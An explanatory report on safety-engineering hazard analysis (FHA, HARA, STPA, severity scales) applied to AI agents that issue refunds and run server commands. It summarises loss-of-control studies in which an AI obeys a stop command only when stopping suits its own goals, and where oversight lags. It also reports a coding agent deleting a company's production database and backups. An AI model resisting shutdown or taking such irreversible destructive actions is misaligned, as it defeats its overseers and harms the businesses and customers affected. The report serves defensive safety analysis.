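The analysis depends on a complete list of functions. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that analysts may miss hazards if the description omits subsidiary or less obvious functions. Even with a complete list, some hazards are hard to find by asking how each function could fail. Eurocontrol's *"Functionally unimaginable" hazards* describes such hazards and recommends brainstorming alongside the functional approach. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* uses the wheel brake example to argue that the aviation process is limited for software-intensive systems.

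The FAA calls for manufacturers to use experienced judgment and coordinate early with the certifying authority, and CATA wants the methods and assumptions agreed early in the programme. Early agreement is feasible because an aircraft has a known purpose and passes through known phases in a known order, from taxi and takeoff to landing. An agent's operator may have no regulator to consult and no comparable sequence to work through.

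Complex software can still fail in ways that are simple to describe. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complicated, but its failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions. By the same reasoning, analysts could describe how an agent's ticket summaries fail without understanding the language model. Failures of the agent's commands on production servers are harder to describe, because the commands' effects vary so widely.

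A standard FHA also doesn't account for hostile users. ARP4761A doesn't cover security threats, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that analysts consider. An agent that reads customers' messages could receive one written to mislead it, and the FHA would leave that case to a separate security analysis.

The FAA makes exceptions where it can't define the circumstances well enough. Emergency evacuations can happen in so many ways that it doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of failures in certain evacuation equipment. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It makes a similar exception for single brake failures, because their outcomes vary too much with the circumstances for a structured analysis. A separate rule limits the effect directly by requiring that a single brake failure at most double the stopping distance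 under braking. CATA adds that manufacturers must still address, at aircraft level, the risk of running off the runway. Similarly, a company that can't list every way its agent might issue a wrong refund could have the tool gateway cap total refunds per day.

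## What does STPA find, and why does it end without a level?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to find safety limits, such as a daily cap on the refunds an agent can issue. A cap like this limits the damage the agent can do, and nobody has to estimate how often the agent will go wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook explains the method, treat safety as a control problem. In their view, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe bounds, whether or not a part has broken. An STPA produces a list of constraints, such as "the automatic brake must not operate during a normal takeoff", and an account of how the system could violate them. It doesn't produce an integrity level such as an ASIL or a DAL.

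### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA analysts begin by listing losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. These can include leaked data, a failed mission or unhappy customers as well as deaths. STPA therefore suits the company with the operations agent better than HARA, which covers only physical injury.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control that but can't control the wind or move the nearby city. An aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground is also a hazard. Brake failure is one possible cause of it, not a hazard itself, and analysts who name components this early tend to overlook other causes. The handbook recommends no more than about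 seven to ten hazards. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system. A controller sends commands, or control actions, to a process below it and receives feedback. Its process model is its internal picture of the process's state. In the handbook's main example, the flight crew command a brake control unit, which commands the wheel brakes. Analysts use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must show whether the aircraft is skidding, and it needs the wheel speeds to determine that. Sometimes analysts can find a flaw from the diagram alone, such as a controller with no feedback about the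 thing it commands.

For the company's agent, the chain runs from the staff who instruct it, through the agent and the tool gateway, to the payment system. The agent's process model is whatever its instructions, memory and recent messages contain about matters such as whether a customer has already had a refund. If the payment system doesn't report completed refunds to the agent, nothing will correct a wrong entry in that model.

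### Unsafe control actions and their causes

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. They check every command in the diagram for four types of error.

| Type of error | Automatic brake, from the handbook | Refunds, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The unit does not brake after landing | The agent does not pay a customer who is owed a refund |
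| Giving the command | The unit brakes during a normal takeoff | The agent repeats a refund that it has already paid |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The unit brakes too long after touchdown | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the returned goods |
| Stopping it too soon or holding it too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft slows to taxi speed | Not applicable, because a refund has no duration |

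The second type includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly or harder on one side. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves. The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the real situation (the aircraft is taking off), not the controller's mistaken belief (the aircraft has landed), because the mistake is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

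In that step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to loss scenarios, which explain how it could happen. Suppose the brake unit doesn't brake after landing. The unit may have failed, but this can also happen when every part is working. While the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment. The unit's process model then wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped, so the unit doesn't brake. Analysts also look for cases in which the controller sends the right command but the brakes don't receive it, perhaps because of a wiring error. To cover sabotage, which a standard FHA leaves out, they consider how an adversary could cause the same scenario, for example by faking the wheel speeds.

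### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software stopped the pilots from reversing the engines' thrust in flight. The software's conditions for recognising a landing included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. On one landing, the software held back the thrust reversers for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots couldn't override it. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. Leveson and Thomas explain that a wet runway can cause such an overrun because the wheels hydroplane and spin too slowly for the software to recognise the landing.

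They also describe how anti-theft devices stopped a car ferry service in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Two of an agent's functions could conflict in the same way, even if each does exactly what its designers wanted.

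An FHA covers a loss of deceleration on landing whatever the cause, so analysts could have classed the A320's accident as severe. That class alone wouldn't have revealed that the software's test for whether the plane had landed was wrong for a wet runway. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that more rigorous software development doesn't make requirements more complete. The British study of control system incidents attributed 44% of them primarily to the specification, which is too few to support "almost all". Aviation's development assurance covers mistakes in requirements as well as code, so her criticism applies best to schemes in which a higher grade only means more careful programming and testing.

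In 2014, Leveson and her colleagues compared STPA with the aviation process. They used STPA to reanalyse the wheel brake system that serves as the worked example in ARP 4761, the guide to aircraft safety assessment. A mailing-list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes their conclusion that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The handbook's brake analysis illustrates such hazards. In one case, the crew switch off the brake unit while it is working normally and they still need its anti-skid function. In another, they see a fault warning but leave the unit on because their procedures don't mention switching it off.

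The people who made the comparison were not neutral. Leveson developed STPA and wrote its handbook with Thomas, and the two of them wrote the published version of the comparison, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, with Fleming. As Matthew Squair pointed out on the mailing list, they also compared their own full analysis with an illustration in a guide. Ladkin (2014), replying under the same title, considered this a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. He agreed that engineers must do better than the traditional methods.

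According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found everything that older methods found, and more, in every comparison. But on a car's collision-avoidance system, it gave similar results to failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that goes through components one by one. The FAA has published a further study, Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), but it too has an STPA proponent among its authors, and it doesn't represent FAA policy. STPA seems to prompt analysts to consider software and people more thoroughly, but how much more it finds than a good FHA is uncertain.

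### From a calendar leak to an enforceable rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a shortened version of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The email notifying colleagues of the change then discloses the appointment, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work.

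The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely notice, so another loss is a late update. The analysts look for behaviour that could cause each loss, and decide which losses are important enough to address. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements. Notifications may contain only essential details of the event, and may include private reasons for the change only if the user authorises them. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

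A language model might ignore these sentences, and nobody can prove that it won't, so the next step is to rewrite them as conditions that ordinary software can check. All details of an event count as private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email may not contain data that is private from its recipient. The second requirement becomes an ordering rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change. Software outside the agent, in effect a tool gateway, would intercept each tool call and apply four kinds of rule.

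| Rule | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Putting private data into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Sending one email per attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | Sending the first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

To apply these rules, the software needs information about which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has only minimal, optional labels for this. Doshi and colleagues propose at least three compulsory labels: what a tool can do (read, write or execute), how confidential its data is, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The software could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to outside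 systems. If a label left it unclear whether data was personal, the software could prompt the user to clarify.

None of this software exists yet. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying the participants, were still possible. This is evidence that the rules can block the leak without making the agent useless. But the test did not involve a real agent, and the guarantee depends on correct labels. If the calendar labels the clinic appointment as public, the rules will allow it into an outside email.

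Constraints can also conflict. The strictest policy in the paper blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. The agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, and every change requires an email, so under that policy it couldn't change anything after finding one. The developers would have to relax one of the rules, and the analysis doesn't rank the rules by importance. Doshi and colleagues also chose a narrow agent because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. The company's agent has a narrow job when it issues refunds, but is much closer to general-purpose when it runs commands on production servers.

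### Two studies of loss of control

STPA treats accidents as control problems, so it suits the study of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) consider a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI model. They list ways an AI could make the controller, the controlled process, and the paths for commands and feedback inadequate. In one scenario, the AI has goals that its designers didn't intend, and it obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with those goals. In others, the AI acts faster than its controllers can follow.

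The result is a table of prompts for analysts in the fourth step. The study demonstrates them on one case, an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. The study leaves out systems with several interacting agents and systems that modify their own training. Barrett and colleagues didn't compare their approach with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every way that control could be lost.

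In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a more specific system, a typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own code. They reconstructed this company from public documents and defined six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Their control structure has an oversight team at the top, followed by the software engineers, the agent and the code.

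In one of their unsafe control actions, the oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the problem but been delayed by its own decision procedures, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. The shutdown command works in both scenarios, so testing it would not reveal either delay. Carlucci and colleagues also point out a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

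These are candidate hazards, because nobody has checked them against a real company's controls. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank them. A ranking would require data on how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, and AI companies don't publish either. The researchers argue that estimates based on the public record would look better supported by data than they are, so they leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its records.

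### Why the analysis stops at constraints

Even with full access to those records, an STPA wouldn't produce a grade, because Leveson and Thomas designed it as a worst-case method. Suppose the automatic brake operates during a normal takeoff. The pilots might notice immediately, switch off the unit and take off safely, or the aircraft might have a strong tailwind and already be past the speed at which the crew must commit to the takeoff. Analysts don't estimate which is more likely. They also keep the unsafe action on their list even if the aircraft has a backup system, since they want to prevent the error either way and the backup might not work.

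This removes most of the information that HARA and FHA use to distinguish cases. Analysts assume that the dangerous situation arises, so exposure can't lower the result. They don't count on the driver or pilot to recover, so controllability and crew warnings can't lower it either. Only severity remains, and Leveson acknowledges that a worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity when consequences are uncertain. FHA avoids this by considering nothing worse than the worst credible case.

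A constraint is also either met or violated, with no degrees in between. "The unit must not brake during a normal takeoff" specifies what developers have to prevent, but not how many tests or reviews are enough. An integrity level is meant to set that amount, so a project may well need both.

### The case against risk matrices

The usual way to rank hazards is a risk matrix, a table that combines severity with likelihood. The one in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, gives results from "low" to "high". Leveson thinks such tables are often badly wrong, mainly because nobody can predict the likelihood of software errors or human behaviour in a new system. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a way for it to happen.

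Leveson's main example is the Black Hawk helicopter. The official analysts rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the aircraft had redundant hardware and its developers had followed a rigorous software process. Redundant hardware protects against parts wearing out but not against design errors. Leveson reports that STPA identified realistic and relatively likely scenarios for all the specific failures that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. The official analysts had also rated failures one at a time, although a crew that could cope with either poor visibility or the loss of an altitude reading might not cope with both at once.

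In Leveson's other example, a naval vessel went into service on the basis of an official risk assessment, and the people responsible ignored the STPA. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like one of the STPA scenarios. She calls her evidence anecdotal, and both examples come from her own experience of applying STPA. She doesn't know of any scientific evaluation of the risk matrix, so it isn't clear how often matrices mislead people.

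Her argument is also weaker against integrity levels than against matrices, because neither an ASIL nor a DAL depends on a guess about how often the function will fail. But analysts do have to make assumptions about drivers in HARA and pilots in FHA, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed how badly wrong those assumptions can be. HARA also excludes accidents in which the system does what its designers intended. Leveson (2026) similarly argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that older safety tools in general rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents.

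In practice, a team with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They explored remedies for just three hazards, and report 10 to 15 possible remedies per hazard. Choosing three hazards out of 50 means ranking them, even if nobody writes down the criteria. Yoo and Gregorian (2021), in *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix*, want to improve the risk matrix partly because it is widely used, and Leveson also proposes repairing it instead of abandoning it.

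### Three ways to add a rank

The simplest way is to rank the losses. In an STPA, analysts link each hazard to the losses it can cause and each unsafe control action to its hazards, so they can use the ranking of losses to rank the hazards and actions too. Suppose the company ranks leaked customer data first, an outage second, money paid in error third and wasted staff time fourth. Emailing one customer's details to another would then rank first, and repeating a refund would rank third. An action that could cause several losses would take the highest of their ranks.

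Ranking hazards this way takes little effort, but it is crude. Six of the eight sample hazards in Leveson and Thomas's handbook can lead to death or injury, so all six would share the top rank. They include an aircraft breaking up in flight and an aircraft straying off a taxiway. By contrast, aviation regulators divide runway overruns alone into three severity classes. A ranking also gives only an order, so the company would still have to decide how much rigour the top rank requires.

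A second option is to use STPA to find the cases and another method to grade them. "The automatic brake operates during a normal takeoff" contains a malfunction (unwanted braking) and a situation (the takeoff run). In an FHA, that is a failure condition in a flight phase, and analysts can classify its worst credible effect. In HARA, a similar statement about a car would be a hazardous event, which analysts could rate for severity, exposure and controllability. The combination seems sensible, because STPA is better at finding cases than at comparing them. But the grade has the same weaknesses as before, including that the exposure rating depends on how analysts divide up situations. HARA also leaves out some cases, such as the calendar agent's email, because it injured nobody.

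Leveson proposes changing what goes into the matrix. Analysts would rate hazards instead of component failures, and take the severity from the stakeholders' ranking of losses. Instead of guessing the likelihood, they would use the STPA scenarios to judge how strong the potential controls are. A duplicate refund that software can block outright would presumably get a better score than a misleading summary that only an attentive reader would catch.

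That is a reasonable way to decide where to spend effort, but it could cause trouble if the company used it to set an integrity level. If the company lowered the level for refunds because a gateway could block duplicates, its developers might then build the gateway to that lower level, which is the same problem as with the lane-centering system's limiter.

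## How is severity graded when nobody is physically injured?

The company could rank leaked customer data above an outage, but it would still need a scale to grade a particular leak or outage. HARA's injury scale is too coarse for this, because almost any mistake by the operations agent would be S0 (no injuries) and therefore QM. Most harm from office and coding agents is lost data, money, privacy or service. OpenAI researchers wrote a severity scale in 2022 that covers some of this harm, and car makers have a broader one for rating cyberattacks.

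### The severity scale for Codex

The original Codex was an OpenAI language model that wrote code from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) argued that the standard severity definitions didn't cover the new harms language models could cause, so they wrote four categories of their own.

| Category | Harm to people | Other losses | Environmental damage |
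|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" | Loss of the system | Significant and irreversible |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm such as radicalisation or discrimination that could put several people in hospital | Consequential errors affecting many people | Significant but reversible |
| 3. Major | Injury | Consequential errors affecting a few people | Moderate and reversible |
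| 4. Minor | Injury with no long-term effects | Consequential errors with no long-term effects | Minimal |

A consequential error occurs when the model's output leads people or institutions to a misjudgement that worsens someone's life, for example by denying them an important service. Unlike HARA's injury scale, this scale takes account of how many people an error affects and whether environmental damage is reversible. But it doesn't take account of whether lost data can be recovered. A deleted customer database could be rated catastrophic as a "loss of the system" or critical as an error affecting many people, and a good backup wouldn't clearly change either rating. Khlaaf and colleagues also define "direct harm" to include emotional injury and property damage, so on a literal reading an abusive message could be in the same category as a death.

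To compare hazards, the hazard analysis of Codex combined severity with likelihood in a hazard risk index. Likelihood runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable), using the qualitative levels of the US military's MIL-STD-882E. The analysts had no figures for how often Codex would cause harm, so they tested what it could do and used the results to inform their estimates. Codex struggled with tasks that involved four or more interdependent variables and failed at programs that had to coordinate several processes at once. They therefore rated the hazard of someone using it to build a weapons system as 1E, catastrophic but improbable.

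A capability test works fairly well for that hazard, because a model that can't write the code can't contribute much to the weapon. It is less useful for accidents, because Codex could certainly produce buggy code and the test couldn't show how often programmers would miss the bugs. Any rating based on what a model can't do also becomes outdated when the model improves, which is why Khlaaf and colleagues wanted continuous evaluation.

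The index determines who has to act. At 2B, for instance, the developers must stop and fix the problem, while at 2C senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. Two of the three sample hazards, biased code and buggy code, started at 2B and fell to 2C with controls such as usage policies and security tools. The weapons hazard went from 1E to 3E, mainly through limits on how much code a user could generate. This is odd because such limits might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that how much each control lowers the index was still an open question.

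Their framework is now mostly of historical interest. It covered a model that suggested code to a programmer, not an agent that runs commands itself. Developers' frameworks now tend to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Those thresholds concern extreme risks, so they don't help a company grade a deleted database.

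### Four separate ratings for a cyberattack

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, comes closer to what the company needs. Analysts describe a "damage scenario", meaning a bad outcome for road users, and separately rate its safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating comes from HARA's severity classes, where S3 counts as severe.

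*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's example of a headlamp. In one scenario, an attacker sends a false signal that switches the headlamp off at night and the car hits a tree, which is a severe safety impact. In another, the attacker floods the car's network with messages and the headlamp stays on low beam, which is a moderate operational impact.

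Analysts then rate how feasible the attack is and look up a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example table, a severe impact has a risk value of 2 if the attack is very hard and 5 if it is easy, while a negligible impact has a value of 1 however feasible the attack is. The false signal has medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. Like an integrity level, the standard's optional cybersecurity assurance level can set how thorough the development work must be.

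The company can use the impact ratings without the feasibility ratings, because losing a database does the same damage whether an attacker deletes it or an agent deletes it by mistake. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which adapts the car standard to energy storage, also rates only impact, much as FHA relies on severity. It leaves out feasibility, which depends on data from each site, and assumes that every threat needs treatment.

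### Deleting a customer database

The standard lets organisations use their own rating scales if they map them to the four standard levels. Suppose the company rates a financial loss as negligible below $10,000, moderate below $100,000, major below $1 million and severe at $1 million or more. It rates an outage as negligible if it lasts less than an hour, moderate if less than a day, major if less than a week and severe if longer. An outage costs $5,000 an hour in lost sales, and staff can rebuild a lost record from old payments and emails for $10.

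| What happens after the agent deletes the records | Outage | Cost | Operational | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 records; the company restores a backup in 4 hours | 4 hours | $20,000 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 100,000 records; restoring the backup takes 3 days | 72 hours | $360,000 | Major | Major |
| 100,000 records and no backup; the shop reopens after 4 hours and staff rebuild the records | 4 hours | $1.02 million | Moderate | Severe |
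| 50 records and no backup; the shop reopens after 4 hours and staff rebuild the records | 4 hours | $20,500 | Moderate | Moderate |

The agent's mistake is much the same in every row. A slower recovery raises both ratings from moderate to major. Without a backup, the financial rating goes from moderate to severe, even though the outage lasts no longer than in the first row. If the agent deletes only 50 records, the rating drops back to moderate.

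The number of people affected also depends on how the company defines the event. One duplicate refund of $20 is negligible, but 10,000 of them cost $200,000, which is major. An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, so the company should rate the combined harm of all the errors that could happen before someone stops the agent.

Reversibility is harder to judge in advance than the table suggests. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, as Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.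 PocketOS still had a usable copy, but it was three months old.

An analyst who knew only that PocketOS kept backups might have chosen the first row of the table. After the deletion, the third row would have seemed right. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared, but the recovery came too late to prevent the disruption. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage, which would be major on the company's scale.

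Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how the agent carries it out. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same kind of recovery after erasing data with a database command. The reply called the two cases very different, because Railway keeps safeguards for deleted volumes. The company's agent could delete data either way when it runs commands on production servers, so the company should count a backup only if the agent can't delete it and staff have practised restoring from it.

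### Taking the worst rating

Analysts often need a single rating for an event that causes several kinds of harm. They usually take the worst of the separate ratings, according to *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* by Bühl, whose employer, itemis, sells software for these analyses. FHA does the same when a failure's effects fall into different classes. The deletion without a backup would be rated severe for the company because its financial rating is severe.

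Using the worst of the four ratings as the overall severity is simple, and it prevents a severe privacy breach from being averaged away by three negligible ratings. But it assumes that "severe" is equally bad in every category, although ISO/SAE 21434 gives no weights for comparing them. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) rates an attack on the brakes or accelerator as severe for safety, and one that exposes personal data as severe for privacy. Both therefore have a severe overall impact, although only the first could directly cause a crash. Analysts can reduce this problem by setting the thresholds for the four categories together, so that the people affected would find a severe result about equally bad in each.

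Taking the worst rating also ignores harm that adds up across categories. If an incident causes a major outage, a major financial loss and a major privacy breach, it is still rated major, as it would be for the outage alone. Adding a category can raise the rating but never lower it, so a company that adds reputation and legal trouble to its list will probably end up with more severe ratings.

Some analysts have used other methods. *ACTISM* (2024) combines scores for the four kinds of harm into one impact score and compares it with fixed thresholds. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on vehicle cameras, rates only safety and operational damage, because the standard gives no weights and these two matter most for a car. Rating only those two for an agent that handles customer records would leave out the categories where much of the harm is likely to occur.

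### Converting everything to money

Different kinds of harm can be added together if each is given a monetary value. If the outage, the financial loss and the privacy breach are each valued at $400,000, the total is $1.2 million, and the incident is severe. The database example already uses this method to combine lost sales with the cost of rebuilding records.

Harm that has no market price is hard to value in dollars. Suppose the agent emails the details of 5,000 customers to a stranger. At $100 per customer, the damage is $500,000 and the rating is major. At $300, it is $1.5 million and severe. The rating changes at $200 per customer, and nothing about the leak shows which price is right. Using one price for everyone also overlooks that the same disclosure could be trivial for one customer and dangerous for another who is hiding from a violent former partner.

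A company's own costs may be much lower than the harm, but it will be tempted to grade severity by them because it can look them up. If it sends each of the 5,000 customers a $1 voucher and nobody sues, the leak costs it $5,000 and counts as negligible.

Measuring severity in money therefore seems useful for financial harm and outages, where prices exist, but not for privacy or injury. The company would do better to keep the four ratings separate and use the worst one when it needs a single rating. To account for harm that adds up across categories, it can raise that rating by one class when several categories share the worst rating. This adjustment is arbitrary, but reviewers can see it, whereas they could easily overlook a price per leaked record within a total.

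### Who is harmed and who decides

The people who rate harm are often not the ones who suffer it, so ISO/SAE 21434 has analysts rate damage from the road user's viewpoint. In Bühl's example, road users include oncoming drivers dazzled by a headlamp stuck on high beam, even though they didn't buy the car. Analysts may also rate the manufacturer's losses, but the standard doesn't require it.

After the PocketOS deletion, some car rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Those companies had to do emergency manual work, although they hadn't chosen the coding agent or decided where PocketOS kept its backups. The incentives can be worse when a company benefits from its agent's mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund to each of 4,000 customers, the company keeps $200,000 that it owes them. Grading severity by the company's own costs would rate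 this mistake negligible, even though the customers' losses make it major.

Bühl warns that two analysts who consider different groups of people will produce ratings that aren't comparable, and that nobody will notice because each analysis is internally consistent. He recommends that an organisation decide once whose harm counts and which categories to use. He also considers impact rating the most subjective step of the analysis. Analysts who disagree about an attack's feasibility can argue about the time or equipment it needs, but impact has no similar breakdown.

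Bühl proposes a shared catalogue of rated consequences, which he says makes ratings consistent but not objective. A catalogue can still mislead if it rates attack methods instead of consequences. Marques and colleagues took severities from a public catalogue of attack methods and got a risk value of 3 for the headlamp attack, where the standard's example has 4. They attribute the difference to how they calculated feasibility, but severity matters just as much here. The catalogue lists the typical severity of that type of Bluetooth attack as "high", one step below the top class, and the top class would have given a risk value of 4. A typical severity can't reflect that this attack turns off a headlamp at night. Similarly, "delete a file" has no fixed severity for an agent, because the file could be a draft or the only copy of the customer database.

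Khlaaf and colleagues recommended that a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law carry out the assessment. They also considered whether harm would fall mainly on one group, and treated such harm as critical when they rated biased code. The company could also ask some customers to review its thresholds. It should at least have someone outside the team that runs the agent check the ratings, because that team has the same incentive to keep them low as a car maker assigning ASILs.

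## What should be rated when an agent's tasks cannot be listed?

To rate severity, HARA and FHA both start from a finite list of functions, which is possible because engineers decide what the machine is for before they build it. The operations agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so its tasks include anything that staff or customers can describe. "Run commands on production servers" is one line in the company's list of functions, but it covers both checking free disk space and erasing the disk.

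*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for household robots, which have an effectively infinite number of functions if they accept open-ended requests. The company can still analyse hazards, but it has to list something other than functions.

### Five things the company could rate

| What to rate | Is the list finite? | What it misses | Who can compile it |
|---|---|---|---|
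| The model | Yes, usually one entry | What the model can affect, and so how bad a mistake would be | The developer or the operator |
| The deployed agent | Yes, one entry per configuration | Differences between its tasks, and its effects on other agents | The operator |
| The task type | The headings are finite, but the tasks under them aren't | Unforeseen tasks, and tasks that fall under several headings | The operator, with the staff who use the agent |
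| The tool call | The tools are finite, but the possible calls usually aren't | Why the agent makes a call, and harm from several calls together | The operator, with the tools' authors |
| The effect on the outside world | Yes, if the kinds of effect are broad | How the agent could cause it | The operator, with the people affected |

The model is the easiest part to list, but rating it is the least informative. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but the tools determine whether this leads to harmful actions. The same model could summarise tickets for one company and move money for another, so a developer can study how it fails without knowing how much harm those failures would do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) left severity out of their guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent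 Systems*, for a similar reason, because it depends on the deployment.

Rating the deployed agent solves this problem, because the entry includes the agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its model. But it puts the ticket summaries and the server commands in the same entry. It also covers only one agent at a time. Reid and colleagues describe a personnel agent that processes new employees and must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. If the personnel agent records the wrong job title, the IT agent could give a new employee access to confidential files without making a mistake itself.

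Task types are the agent functions in the company's original list. They are easy to discuss with staff, but real requests don't fit neatly under them. "Sort out Mrs Patel's complaint" could involve a summary, an email, a refund and a change to her record. Even a very long list wouldn't remove the need for judgment. Stein used a language model to match agent tools to the 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Human experts agreed with the model 78% of the time about which of 12 broad domains a tool belonged to. The more specific matches were less reliable, so Stein relied mainly on the broad domains. Customers' requests are probably no easier to sort than these tools, which already had written descriptions.

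An advantage of tool calls is that software can inspect them before they run. The tool gateway can detect that the agent is trying to refund $20 on a particular order, however the customer phrased the request. But it can't always determine whether the refund is deserved, because the call looks the same either way.

Severity is a property of effects such as lost records, money paid in error, disclosed data or a stopped service. STPA's list of losses contains effects like these. The list stays short because its entries are broad, but it doesn't show which of the agent's actions could lead to each effect. Some effects also happen through people's actions. For example, if the agent emails a customer the wrong bank details, the customer makes the mistaken payment.

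The company can combine three of these. It can rate the severity of each effect and use the list of tools to work out which effects this deployed agent could cause. The payment tool can pay money in error, the mail tool can disclose data, and the tool that edits records can destroy them. This covers instructions that nobody foresaw, because even if a customer talks the agent into doing something absurd, the agent has to do it with one of its tools.

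### Why tools can be listed when tasks can't

An operator cannot list everything customers might ask an agent to do, but can list the agent's tools and permissions. Someone has to connect each tool before the agent can use it, so the operator has a complete list before the first request arrives, and the tool gateway can reject a call to anything else. An administrator can also look up what an account is permitted to do, such as which tables it may change or how large a refund it may issue.

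A general tool removes much of this advantage. A command shell, which runs whatever commands it receives, is one entry in the list of tools, but an agent can use it to delete files, query a database, send data across the network or write a new program. If the machine stores a password for the payment system, the agent may also be able to issue refunds through the shell, even though the company never connected the payment tool.

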